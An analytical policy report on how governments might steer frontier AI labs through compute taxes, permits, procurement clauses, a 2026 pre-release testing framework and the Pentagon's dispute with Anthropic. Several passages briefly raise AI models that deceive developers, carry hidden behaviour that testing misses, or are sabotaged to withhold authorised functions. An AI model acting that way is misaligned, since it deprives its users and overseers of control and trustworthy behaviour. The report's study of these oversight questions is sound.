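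A tax on computing power high enough to matter might drive data centres abroad, as ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) warns. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing the tokens (pieces of text) that models process, at the point of sale. The tax would depend on where the customer is, so a company could not avoid it by moving its data centres. But a token tax would not cover training, and by making customers less profitable, it might encourage a lab with plenty of investors' money to shift chips from serving customers to capability research.

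### Public compute for chosen users

A government can buy computing power and offer it cheaply to users it favours, instead of raising the price for everyone. Existing programmes mostly serve universities, start-ups and public bodies, and are small by the standards of frontier labs.

The American programme, the National AI Research Resource, began as a pilot in January 2024 with computing time from federal agencies and companies. Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged support worth about $50 million, roughly what one 100-megawatt data centre earns in a week. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had an estimated 100,000 chips of a newer type.

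The European Union has more ambitious plans. It has promised up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, about as many as Abilene had in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that construction had not begun, more than a year after the announcement. They suspect that the programme will direct money to data centres that take far longer to build than commercial ones.

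These measures give a government little influence over a frontier lab that already has its own clusters. Offering half-price computing at a useful scale would be very expensive. At Carnegie's prices, halving the price of computing from a single 100-megawatt data centre would cost about $1.2 billion a year, and frontier labs now plan sites that draw gigawatts.

Public compute is probably more useful for people who check the labs' work. Outside evaluators need enough chips to run and modify a frontier model, but not to train one. Carnegie puts the price of renting one of Nvidia's GB200 chips at about $10 an hour, so 1,000 of them would cost about $88 million a year. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would rent about 114 for a year. A modest public cluster would therefore add very little to the race but could greatly help independent testing, provided that labs also gave the testers access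 to their models.

### Faster land, permits and power

A government can also help companies build data centres faster, which costs taxpayers much less than supplying chips. The clearest American attempt was the order on AI infrastructure that President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three federal sites where companies could build data centres for frontier AI. The government would lease the land to the companies and speed up permits and grid connections.

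In return, companies had to pay for construction, bring enough clean power to match their demand, and meet standards for physical and computer security. Models developed on the sites were also to be evaluated for their national security implications. The order was a differential incentive because any company could refuse its terms and build elsewhere.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had proposed a similar bargain. Under its plan for "special compute zones", the government would make permits and power easier to get in selected areas, and companies building there would accept strict security requirements. The main aim was to keep the largest clusters in America and stop foreign spies from stealing the models. Officials can inspect this security more easily than safety, because they can check locks, staff vetting and access logs, but it doesn't prevent a lab from building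 a dangerous model.

President Trump revoked the Biden order in July 2025. The order that replaced it also offers federal land and faster permits, but a data centre can qualify by adding more than 100 megawatts of demand or costing at least $500 million. It drops the duties that made the Biden order an incentive for safer AI, including the requirement to test models for danger. The Energy Department chose four sites that July.

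Other countries attach conditions too, though usually not about AI safety. Australia has promised regulatory priority to data centres that serve its "national interests", for example by paying for renewable energy. Britain's AI Growth Zones offer cheaper electricity and aim to bring grid connections forward by up to five years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend fast lanes for projects that use clean energy, pay for grid upgrades or agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. A government could add outside testing of models to these criteria.

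The duty would have to bind the lab, but labs often rent compute from a cloud company, which would be the applicant for the permit. The permit could require the cloud company to rent only to labs that accept the tests, but the company might then have to turn away a large customer. The operator also gets most of the benefit before the lab has done anything. A lease that the government can end gives it more power over later conduct than a building permit does, although few officials would want to switch off a data centre that hospitals depended on.

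### Which lever would move companies most

The Carnegie model estimates the life-cycle value of a new 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. It counts twelve years of revenue, building costs, electricity and taxes, adds the value of the business at the end of that period, and discounts future money at about 6% a year. The total for the United States is roughly $10 billion. The first six rows of the table show the model's estimates of what various changes would cost the owner. The last two rows scale the model's results in proportion, and the final row also assumes that the owner pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour before tax.

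| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| Loss of the immediate federal deduction for equipment | $61 million |
| 3% tax on receipts | About $510 million |
| Virginia's electricity tax, if permanent | About $60 million |

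Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that how soon a data centre can start running ("time to power") matters more than energy costs or tax breaks. Delay postpones revenue and can leave borrowed money idle. Cheap land or labour makes little difference, because equipment accounts for about 80% of the initial cost and is priced similarly everywhere. A typical American project takes 24 months from approval to first operation, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates (before any disruption from the war with Iran), 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany.

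That ranking depends on the size of the changes they compare, which are a long delay of one year and fairly small taxes. Their model implies that a 5% change in revenue changes the data centre's value by about 8.5%, so a 3% receipts tax would cost nearly as much as the year's delay. A government can match the value of speed with money, but only with large sums. India's twenty-year tax holiday, for example, could by their estimate save an eligible data centre more than half a billion dollars.

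By contrast, ending the immediate deduction for data centre equipment would barely affect whether or where companies build. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* attributes a bill to do this to Senator Mark Warner.

The figures are rough because much of the relevant data is private and the model uses the same revenue for every country. The model also discounts by whole years, which can distort the cost of short delays. A 100-megawatt site is no longer large enough for frontier training, and a frontier lab would probably value speed even more, because a late cluster can delay a model. The paper's goal is for democracies to attract more data centres than China does, so it gives little attention to whether faster construction would be dangerous.

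Still, delays are so expensive that a fast lane could be a strong incentive. Saving a year on one 100-megawatt data centre would make up for a $500 million loss from delaying a release for outside tests, if the cloud company passed on the savings.

However, faster approval is worth only as much as the delay it avoids. A federal offer of it would be worth little in Texas, which connects new power plants to its grid faster than most of the country. OpenAI's Abilene project there got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. Developers can also avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on site, as about 30% of planned American data centres are expected to do, though turbines are getting scarce. Officials also have a conflict of interest, since speeding up approvals for everyone would make their conditional offer less valuable.

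### Whether the help adds to the race

A conditional benefit can give a lab more compute than it would otherwise have, and in the race models, extra resources can raise or lower the risk.

Gan's equations give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose a fast permit gives a lab 10% more compute throughout the takeoff period. If the lab uses all the extra compute for capability research, the period shortens from 18 months to 17 and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 77%. If it uses it all for safety research, the period stays at 18 months and the chance falls to about 57%. The chance stays at 75% if about a tenth of the extra compute goes to safety and the rest to capability research.

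This result is surprisingly favourable to conditional help, but it relies on Gan's assumption that safety research is very productive, and it covers only one lab. Rivals might speed up in response. A lab can also shift compute between uses as easily as money, so a government would have to set a minimum safety share for all of the lab's compute, not just the new chips.

A lab could also do more safety research without any new chips. Gan's paper on allocation considers a lab that moves compute from serving customers to safety research, especially early in the takeoff period. In the main scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing when any capability arrives. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of the services they would have received during the period.

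Whether a lab should take compute from customer service or from capability research depends on how it divides its compute. The larger the share that goes to capability research, the less a small cut to that research delays better models for customers. Gan finds that cutting research harms customers less than cutting their service once research takes about 64% of compute. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that the lab should take chips from capability research first.

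Some conditional benefits do not increase total compute. If a region's grid can connect only two large data centres this year, moving a careful lab to the front of the queue pushes another applicant back. A chip shortage would have a similar effect, since a lab that got its building early would fill it with chips that others wanted. But if power is the bottleneck and the fast lane leads to new power plants, total compute rises and the objection holds.

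A tax with an exemption for careful labs would avoid the problem more reliably. If the government taxed data centre receipts at 3% but waived the tax on compute rented or used by labs that passed an independent audit, the exemption would be worth roughly as much as a year's head start. The tax would make compute more expensive for everyone else, and it would raise money for the government instead of costing it money. The auditors would face heavy pressure to pass every large customer. A careless lab could also rent compute abroad. In the Carnegie model, a data centre in the Emirates is already worth about 3.5% more than an American one, before counting the effects of the war, and the tax would more than double that gap.

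## Buying rules as a condition of government business

Governments also buy AI, and they can choose suppliers partly by their conduct. If federal agencies bought chatbots only from labs that let outsiders test their models, a lab that refused could still sell to everyone else. Such a rule might not need a new law, because agencies already set many of their own requirements for suppliers. It would also cost the government less than a tax credit or subsidised compute, though suppliers might raise their prices to cover the cost of complying.

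### Floors and discriminators

*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes two forms a buying rule can take. A floor is a minimum condition that a bidder must meet to win the contract. A discriminator is optional, but meeting it improves a bidder's score.

Suppose two equally good labs each have a 50% chance of winning a contract worth $20 million in profit. The agency then gives extra points for outside testing, so a lab that accepts testing when its rival doesn't has a 65% chance. Accepting is worth $3 million to a lab whatever its rival does, since it raises the lab's chance from 50% to 65% if the rival refuses and from 35% to 50% if the rival accepts. If testing costs less than that, both labs accept it. The agency gets two tested models, and each lab still has a 50% chance of winning.

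If testing is a floor, a lab that refuses it cannot win the contract. Accepting is then worth $10 million to a lab whose rival has accepted. But a floor gives labs no reason to do more than the minimum, whereas a discriminator can give more points for more thorough testing. Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often more powerful at first, because suppliers change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. The agency can turn it into a floor later.

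Both forms tend to favour large suppliers. A small company bidding for a contract with $1 million of profit would gain only $150,000 from the same extra points, and the tests might cost it nearly as much as they cost Google.

### Three routes to a mandate

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes three ways a preference can become a requirement. The most formal is an act of Congress, such as Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. It doesn't regulate private sales, but it changed them. Vendors had to document how accessible their products were, other large buyers began to ask for the same documents, and many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions.

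The documents did not always lead to accessible products. The government's 2023 assessment found that fewer than 30% of its most viewed web pages and documents fully met the standards. A rule on AI safety could have the same weakness, because it is much easier for a purchasing officer to check that a safety report exists than to check whether it is right.

The president can also set buying rules without Congress by issuing an executive order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, then writes a memo, and the agencies turn it into contract clauses. FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, began in 2011 as OMB guidance. It soon became a practical requirement for selling them to the government, and Congress put it into law in 2022. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a security scheme for defence contractors, grew out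 of a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon began putting it into contracts in November 2025.

The least visible route is to favour labs contract by contract, without a general rule. An agency can add a preference to a single request for bids, or a contracting officer can consider a lab's participation in government testing when judging whether it is a responsible supplier. A large contractor can also demand the same of its AI suppliers. Outsiders would have to piece such a policy together from thousands of contracts.

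These precedents show that a modest preference can turn into a lasting requirement, but the process can be very slow. CMMC took 15 years, partly because contractors lobbied against it and got it narrowed. A rule that took that long would come too late for the 18-month takeoff that Gan models.

Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. In its 2024 rule on CMMC, the Defense Department estimated that an outside assessment at the scheme's middle level would cost a small firm about $105,000 every three years and a larger one about $118,000. Spread over three years, that is about 3.5% of annual sales for a small firm that sells $1 million a year to the Pentagon, and 0.04% for a larger one that sells $100 million. The estimates leave out the cost of improving security, because the department assumed that firms already met the underlying standards. For FedRAMP, the Government Accountability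 Office reported in 2024 that companies' cost estimates ranged from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than $3 million. Such sums would be minor for a frontier lab but significant for a start-up that builds a product for agencies on top of a lab's model.

### Duties for suppliers' suppliers

Many agencies get AI through an intermediary, such as a cloud platform or a consulting firm, and may have no contract with the lab that trained the model. To reach the lab, a contract can include a "flowdown" clause, which requires the main contractor to put the same duties into its subcontracts. The Energy Department's clause on unbiased AI, for instance, applies to subcontractors at every tier.

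A contractor has reason to pass its duties on to suppliers even when the government doesn't require it. It certifies to the government that it has met the contract's terms, and if it knowingly certifies something false, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses. Tillipman therefore expects contractors to ask AI suppliers for incident reports, cooperation with audits and limits on training with government data. A lab could face the government's conditions through its customers without dealing with the government itself.

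### The June 2026 order

Such a rule could require developers to take part in the framework for testing models before release, which Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony for that draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks and other technology leaders called to object. Less than two weeks later, he signed a version that gave the government 30 days.

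The order's text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells officials to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

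- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer than a month. The order also states that its section on the framework does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

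The tests assess only cyber capabilities. The order doesn't mention biological weapons or models that deceive their developers, so a model could be dangerous in either respect and still fall below the threshold. A covered designation is a warning label, as Tillipman points out, so it would make little sense for an agency to prefer models because they are covered. An agency could prefer labs that take part in the review, but this would reward them for taking part regardless of what the review found.

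Tillipman wrote in June, before the framework existed, so the idea that agencies will make it a condition of business is a forecast. There are some signs that they will. The order directs officials to help agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few agencies can test a frontier model themselves, and no official wants to have chosen a model that later causes a serious breach. A lab that can say it has been through the government's review would therefore have an advantage even if agencies didn't mention the review in their requests for bids.

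### What the government has put in place since August

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and showed it to invited companies three days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. Several agencies share the review, which will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

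During the review, the lab keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access. The limit on employees' access may be the most important term for the race between labs, because labs use unreleased models to write code and run experiments for the next model. A month with limited access could therefore slow their research as well as their sales. But officials asked for models as close to release as possible, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), so a lab could use a model internally for months before the restriction began.

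The framework explicitly exempts open models once developers have released them. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that the government had still not published the framework, and that it was unclear which models it covered and whether labs were allowed to share models with foreign governments.

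### The General Services Administration's AI clause

A more concrete buying rule took effect on 19 October 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, issued a standard clause for purchases of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. GSA used a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. GSA (2026) tells its purchasing staff to follow such deviations in place of the published regulation. The clause took about seven months from its first public draft, compared with 15 years for CMMC, but GSA can also withdraw it quickly.

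The clause mainly protects government data. It covers chatbots, AI agents and office software if a language model is an important part of the product and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The contractor must report a serious violation within 72 hours and document that it chose and supervised its subcontractors carefully. It must also protect any records of how officials use the model that reveal what the government is working on.

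Two provisions concern safety. The contractor must tell the government within seven days if a change to the model significantly weakens its safeguards or makes its answers less accurate or more biased. The government may also run its own automated tests, including safety tests, and may suspend the model at any time. These terms would help an agency notice that a chatbot had become less reliable. They don't govern how a lab trains its next model or how fast it proceeds, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes no duty to join the June framework.

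The first draft, dated February 2026 and published in March, was much broader. The table compares that draft, from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the final clause as Will and Wiley describe it.

| Subject | February draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' own use of AI | Covered if they use it to perform the contract | Generally not covered if the government doesn't receive or use the AI |
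| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow "Unbiased AI Principles" | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Foreign-control conditions remain, but contractors needn't pass them on for fully open models or open-source components |
| Suppliers' suppliers | Main contractor responsible for every AI provider's compliance | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data, and main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them |
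| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the AI after termination for cause | Supplier liable for reasonable costs if it breached the neutrality principles | Liability capped at 25% of the affected order |

Most of these changes respond to suppliers' objections. GSA had already made concessions in a June draft, which protected trade secrets and let a contractor fix a breach before GSA ended its contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That draft still received more than 75 comments.

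*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) summarises the main objections. Palantir, which sells agencies software that runs other companies' models, objected to answering for models it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that the duties would fall on developers who publish models for anyone to download, and that the rule would shut those models out because their developers never see government data and so couldn't comply. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts, which would be leakage within a single government.

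Both complaints were reasonable, though both companies had an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Palantir would rather someone else carried the liability. The final clause only partly addresses the concern about open models. For a model to count as "fully open", its developer has to publish the training data and code as well as the weights, and few developers of the most capable open models do. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba typically publish only the weights, so their models would not qualify for the exception.

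Civil-society groups had different worries. The February draft gave the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and said that the AI must not refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that companies would have to disable safeguards when the government asked. That was broadly right, although the draft didn't require a company to retrain its model, so it would have affected filters and usage policies more than refusals learned in training. Will's account of the final clause doesn't mention the licence or the rule on refusals, but it isn't a complete list of what the clause contains.

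Reactions to the final clause were more favourable. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, expects the "really scaled-back version" to do much less harm. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, also saw improvements but still thought some terms could keep companies out of government work.

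### Opposite uses of the same tool

The neutrality conditions show how easily a government can use purchasing for ends unrelated to safety. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which limits agencies to buying language models that follow the principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. OMB issued a memo on the principles, and agencies began putting them into contracts. The Energy Department made compliance "material" to winning a contract and being paid, and warned that it could end a contract over a breach. Going from the order to contract terms took about a year and is an example of the second of Tillipman's routes.

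GSA's February draft asked for neutral answers and also named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. The final clause drops the list of principles, but it still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and still requires suppliers to show on request how they test for compliance with the principles. Corynne McSherry of EFF, whom Will quotes, isn't sure what the phrase means and worries that the government could use it to reject models whose answers it considers ideological. Tillipman welcomes the changes and thinks they show that the requirement was unworkable both technically and as a contract term.

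A vague condition like this can affect labs' behaviour without anyone enforcing it. If a lab can't tell which answers would lose it a contract, it may train its model to avoid anything the current administration might object to. A later administration might object to the opposite answers.

Purchasing could also support safety reviews. In a May letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended selecting developers, rather than individual models, for review. It argued that a frontier system's capabilities come from the combination of the underlying model, the compute it uses and the software built around it, so a review of one model can miss what the whole system can do. If agencies required such a review as a minimum condition of purchase, a lab would have to open its wider operations to examination, not just submit one safe product, before it sold the government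 anything.

That condition would give labs a reason to be careful, while the February draft's ban on discretionary refusals would have given them a reason to remove safeguards. Yet both could use the same kind of clause, the same flowdown to subcontractors and the same threat of termination. People who support strong purchasing powers because they trust the current condition may not trust whoever writes the next one. Putting the condition in a statute would make it harder to reverse, but Congress has passed very little legislation on frontier AI.

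### How much federal business is worth to a lab

Direct federal revenue is small for the leading labs. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If OpenAI had received the full amount within a year, it would have made up about 1.5% of the company's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. A lab won't delay a release to keep a $200 million contract if it stands to lose $500 million from the delay.

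Federal spending on frontier models could grow. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, most of it on running existing systems. If 5% of that went to frontier models, labs would share about $5 billion a year. A lab with a quarter of the market would have $1.25 billion of revenue at stake, which might justify the $500 million delay if profit margins were high. But $5 billion is less than 1% of what Carnegie estimates the biggest technology companies will spend on computing clusters this year.

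The labs evidently want federal customers for more than the immediate revenue. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for the first year. Cheap early access familiarises officials with a lab's products and may lead to larger contracts later. Approval by a security-conscious customer can also reassure banks and hospitals. Rejection can make them warier, and every lab has seen the government try to shut Anthropic out of federal business.

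A buying condition could put much more pressure on labs if it also covered federal contractors' purchases. Suppose a lab with $20 billion in revenue gets 1% from federal agencies and another 15% from companies that do some federal work. The lab would risk $200 million by refusing a condition that applied only to direct sales, but $3.2 billion if every federal contractor also had to avoid labs that refused.

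GSA's final clause is much closer to the first case, because it generally leaves out AI that contractors use only internally. Suppliers persuaded GSA to narrow the clause, which removed a lot of impractical paperwork but also most of the coverage that would make it hard for a frontier lab to refuse a safety condition.

Conditions on a lab's conduct are more likely to affect the wider market than conditions on its product. Section 508 spread to private customers partly because vendors didn't want to maintain two versions of a product. AI labs already sell government versions of their chatbots, so they can meet a rule on data storage or neutral answers without changing what other customers get. A rule on how a lab tests or guards its frontier model is harder to confine to the government version, because both versions usually come from the same training run.

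OpenAI said within days of the June order that it would take part. This may be a sign that the government's buying power already influences labs, and Tillipman thinks hopes of federal business were part of the reason. But labs also had a chance to help write the terms, and agreeing to a voluntary scheme is a good way to argue against a compulsory one.

### Secrecy, incumbents and accountability

If agencies start favouring labs that take part in the June framework, contract awards will depend partly on a classified threshold. A losing bidder can normally challenge the terms of a request for bids or the way an agency scored its bid. Tillipman warns that such a challenge may not extend to the NSA's benchmark. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and it creates no rights enforceable in court.

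The administration has hidden the framework's ordinary rules as well as its test questions. Hiding the questions is easy to defend, since a published test of hacking ability might teach attackers something, but that reason doesn't extend to the rules. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Hiding the rules makes the incentive weaker as well as less fair. Labs want to know early whether a model in development is likely to be covered, and firms that officials didn't brief may stay out because they know too little about the scheme, according to Semafor.

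Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish the standards and accredit outside testers, while the NSA supplies the classified details of threats in a confidential annex. Developers and courts could then see what a designation meant without seeing the test questions. This seems a clear improvement, though CAISI would need far more money and staff than it has.

The coalition letter led by ARI and the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies invites regulatory capture and could entrench their models. Its 28 signatories included the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). But the framework leaves out open and less advanced models, which spares their developers a month's delay and the cost of a secure facility and could help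 them catch up.

Whether smaller labs gain or lose overall depends on how buyers treat the review. Being excluded from it is an advantage if agencies ignore it, but if they start to treat reviewed models as "government-approved", developers of open models will lack a credential that they have no clear way to earn. Nolan reports that some companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. The government could remove most of this problem by letting any developer ask for a review and telling agencies not to penalise models that fall outside the framework.

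The exclusion also leaves a gap in safety. Open-weight models from Chinese developers are close to the American frontier, and nobody can recall them once they are released. A purchasing rule can keep them out of federal offices, but it has little effect on a developer that doesn't sell to the American government.

The critics' best evidence on accountability comes from outside purchasing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that ten days after the June order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off public sale by imposing export controls on them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a general release. The Center, a progressive think tank, concludes that the framework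 is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has called it a "de facto licensing regime".

The pressure in these episodes came from export law and direct requests, so they don't show that contracts forced anyone to take part. But they do show that a lab can't rely on the order's disclaimer when deciding whether to refuse. The Center also worries about who receives models early, because a president could in theory name one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, and the public might never find out. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

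Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency. Nolan reports that she has argued oversight belongs where "it can be seen and questioned". Such a law could give government buyers a public standard. Without one, a contracting officer who wants to favour careful labs has to rely on a review whose criteria and results may both be secret, and a lab that loses the contract may never learn whether its safety record affected the decision.

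## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the American government used its purchasing power against a single frontier developer, Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for two purposes, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and every military supplier. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

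### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its commercial customers, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude.

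The Pentagon worked under these limits for two years without calling them a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's rivals as well.

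Dario Amodei wrote in emails to the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he wrote that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said Anthropic based these limits on its knowledge of how the models behave, and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducted operations. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

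The Pentagon's main concern was who decides how the military uses a supplier's technology. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's worries were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If that account is right, the military had a reasonable complaint, since it might have had to wait for a company's answer in the middle of an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argues for the government that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

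### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" and keep it from working with any federal agency, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats conflicted, because labelling Anthropic a risk would imply that it endangered national security, while using the Act would imply that it was essential.

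Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. In the post announcing the order, he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work was unrelated to defence.

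Afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

### Two courts, opposite answers

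Hegseth had used two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018, which had to be challenged separately, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In the California case, on 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked both orders of 27 February and the designation under the 2010 law.

In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the risk of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

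Lin's final ruling in August went against the government on nearly every point. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and Lin held that it doesn't apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid military suppliers from dealing with Anthropic. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand.

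By then, the government's technical argument had failed. Anthropic can't reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before deploying it. The government stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

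On 25 September the D.C. Circuit nevertheless ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the 2018 law, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the department considered authorised. The majority also found no breach of the Constitution, so the two courts disagreed about the Constitution as well as the wording of two statutes.

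The majority's fear has some basis, because labs do train models to refuse requests and testing can miss hidden behaviour. But both points apply to every lab, so only distrust of Anthropic itself could justify singling it out. A public argument over contract terms seems weak evidence that a supplier would sabotage its customer, particularly when the supplier had offered to help the customer leave.

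| Government measure | What it restricted | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | All federal use of Anthropic's technology | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Hegseth's order to military suppliers | Any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic's role in national security systems | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld (D.C. Circuit, September) |

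The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude, but the wider ban has failed in court. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to the defence news outlet DefenseScoop (Vincent, 2026). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panel rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

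### What Anthropic lost and its rivals gained

Some of the damage is well documented. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, moved to stop using Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

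The largest loss figures are forecasts. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government didn't rebut this but pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave those reports little weight because the March injunction had already blocked most of the restrictions.

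Nobody knows, then, what the full ban would have cost. But Anthropic's growth suggests it could survive losing the Pentagon alone, since the designation under the 2018 law was in force throughout.

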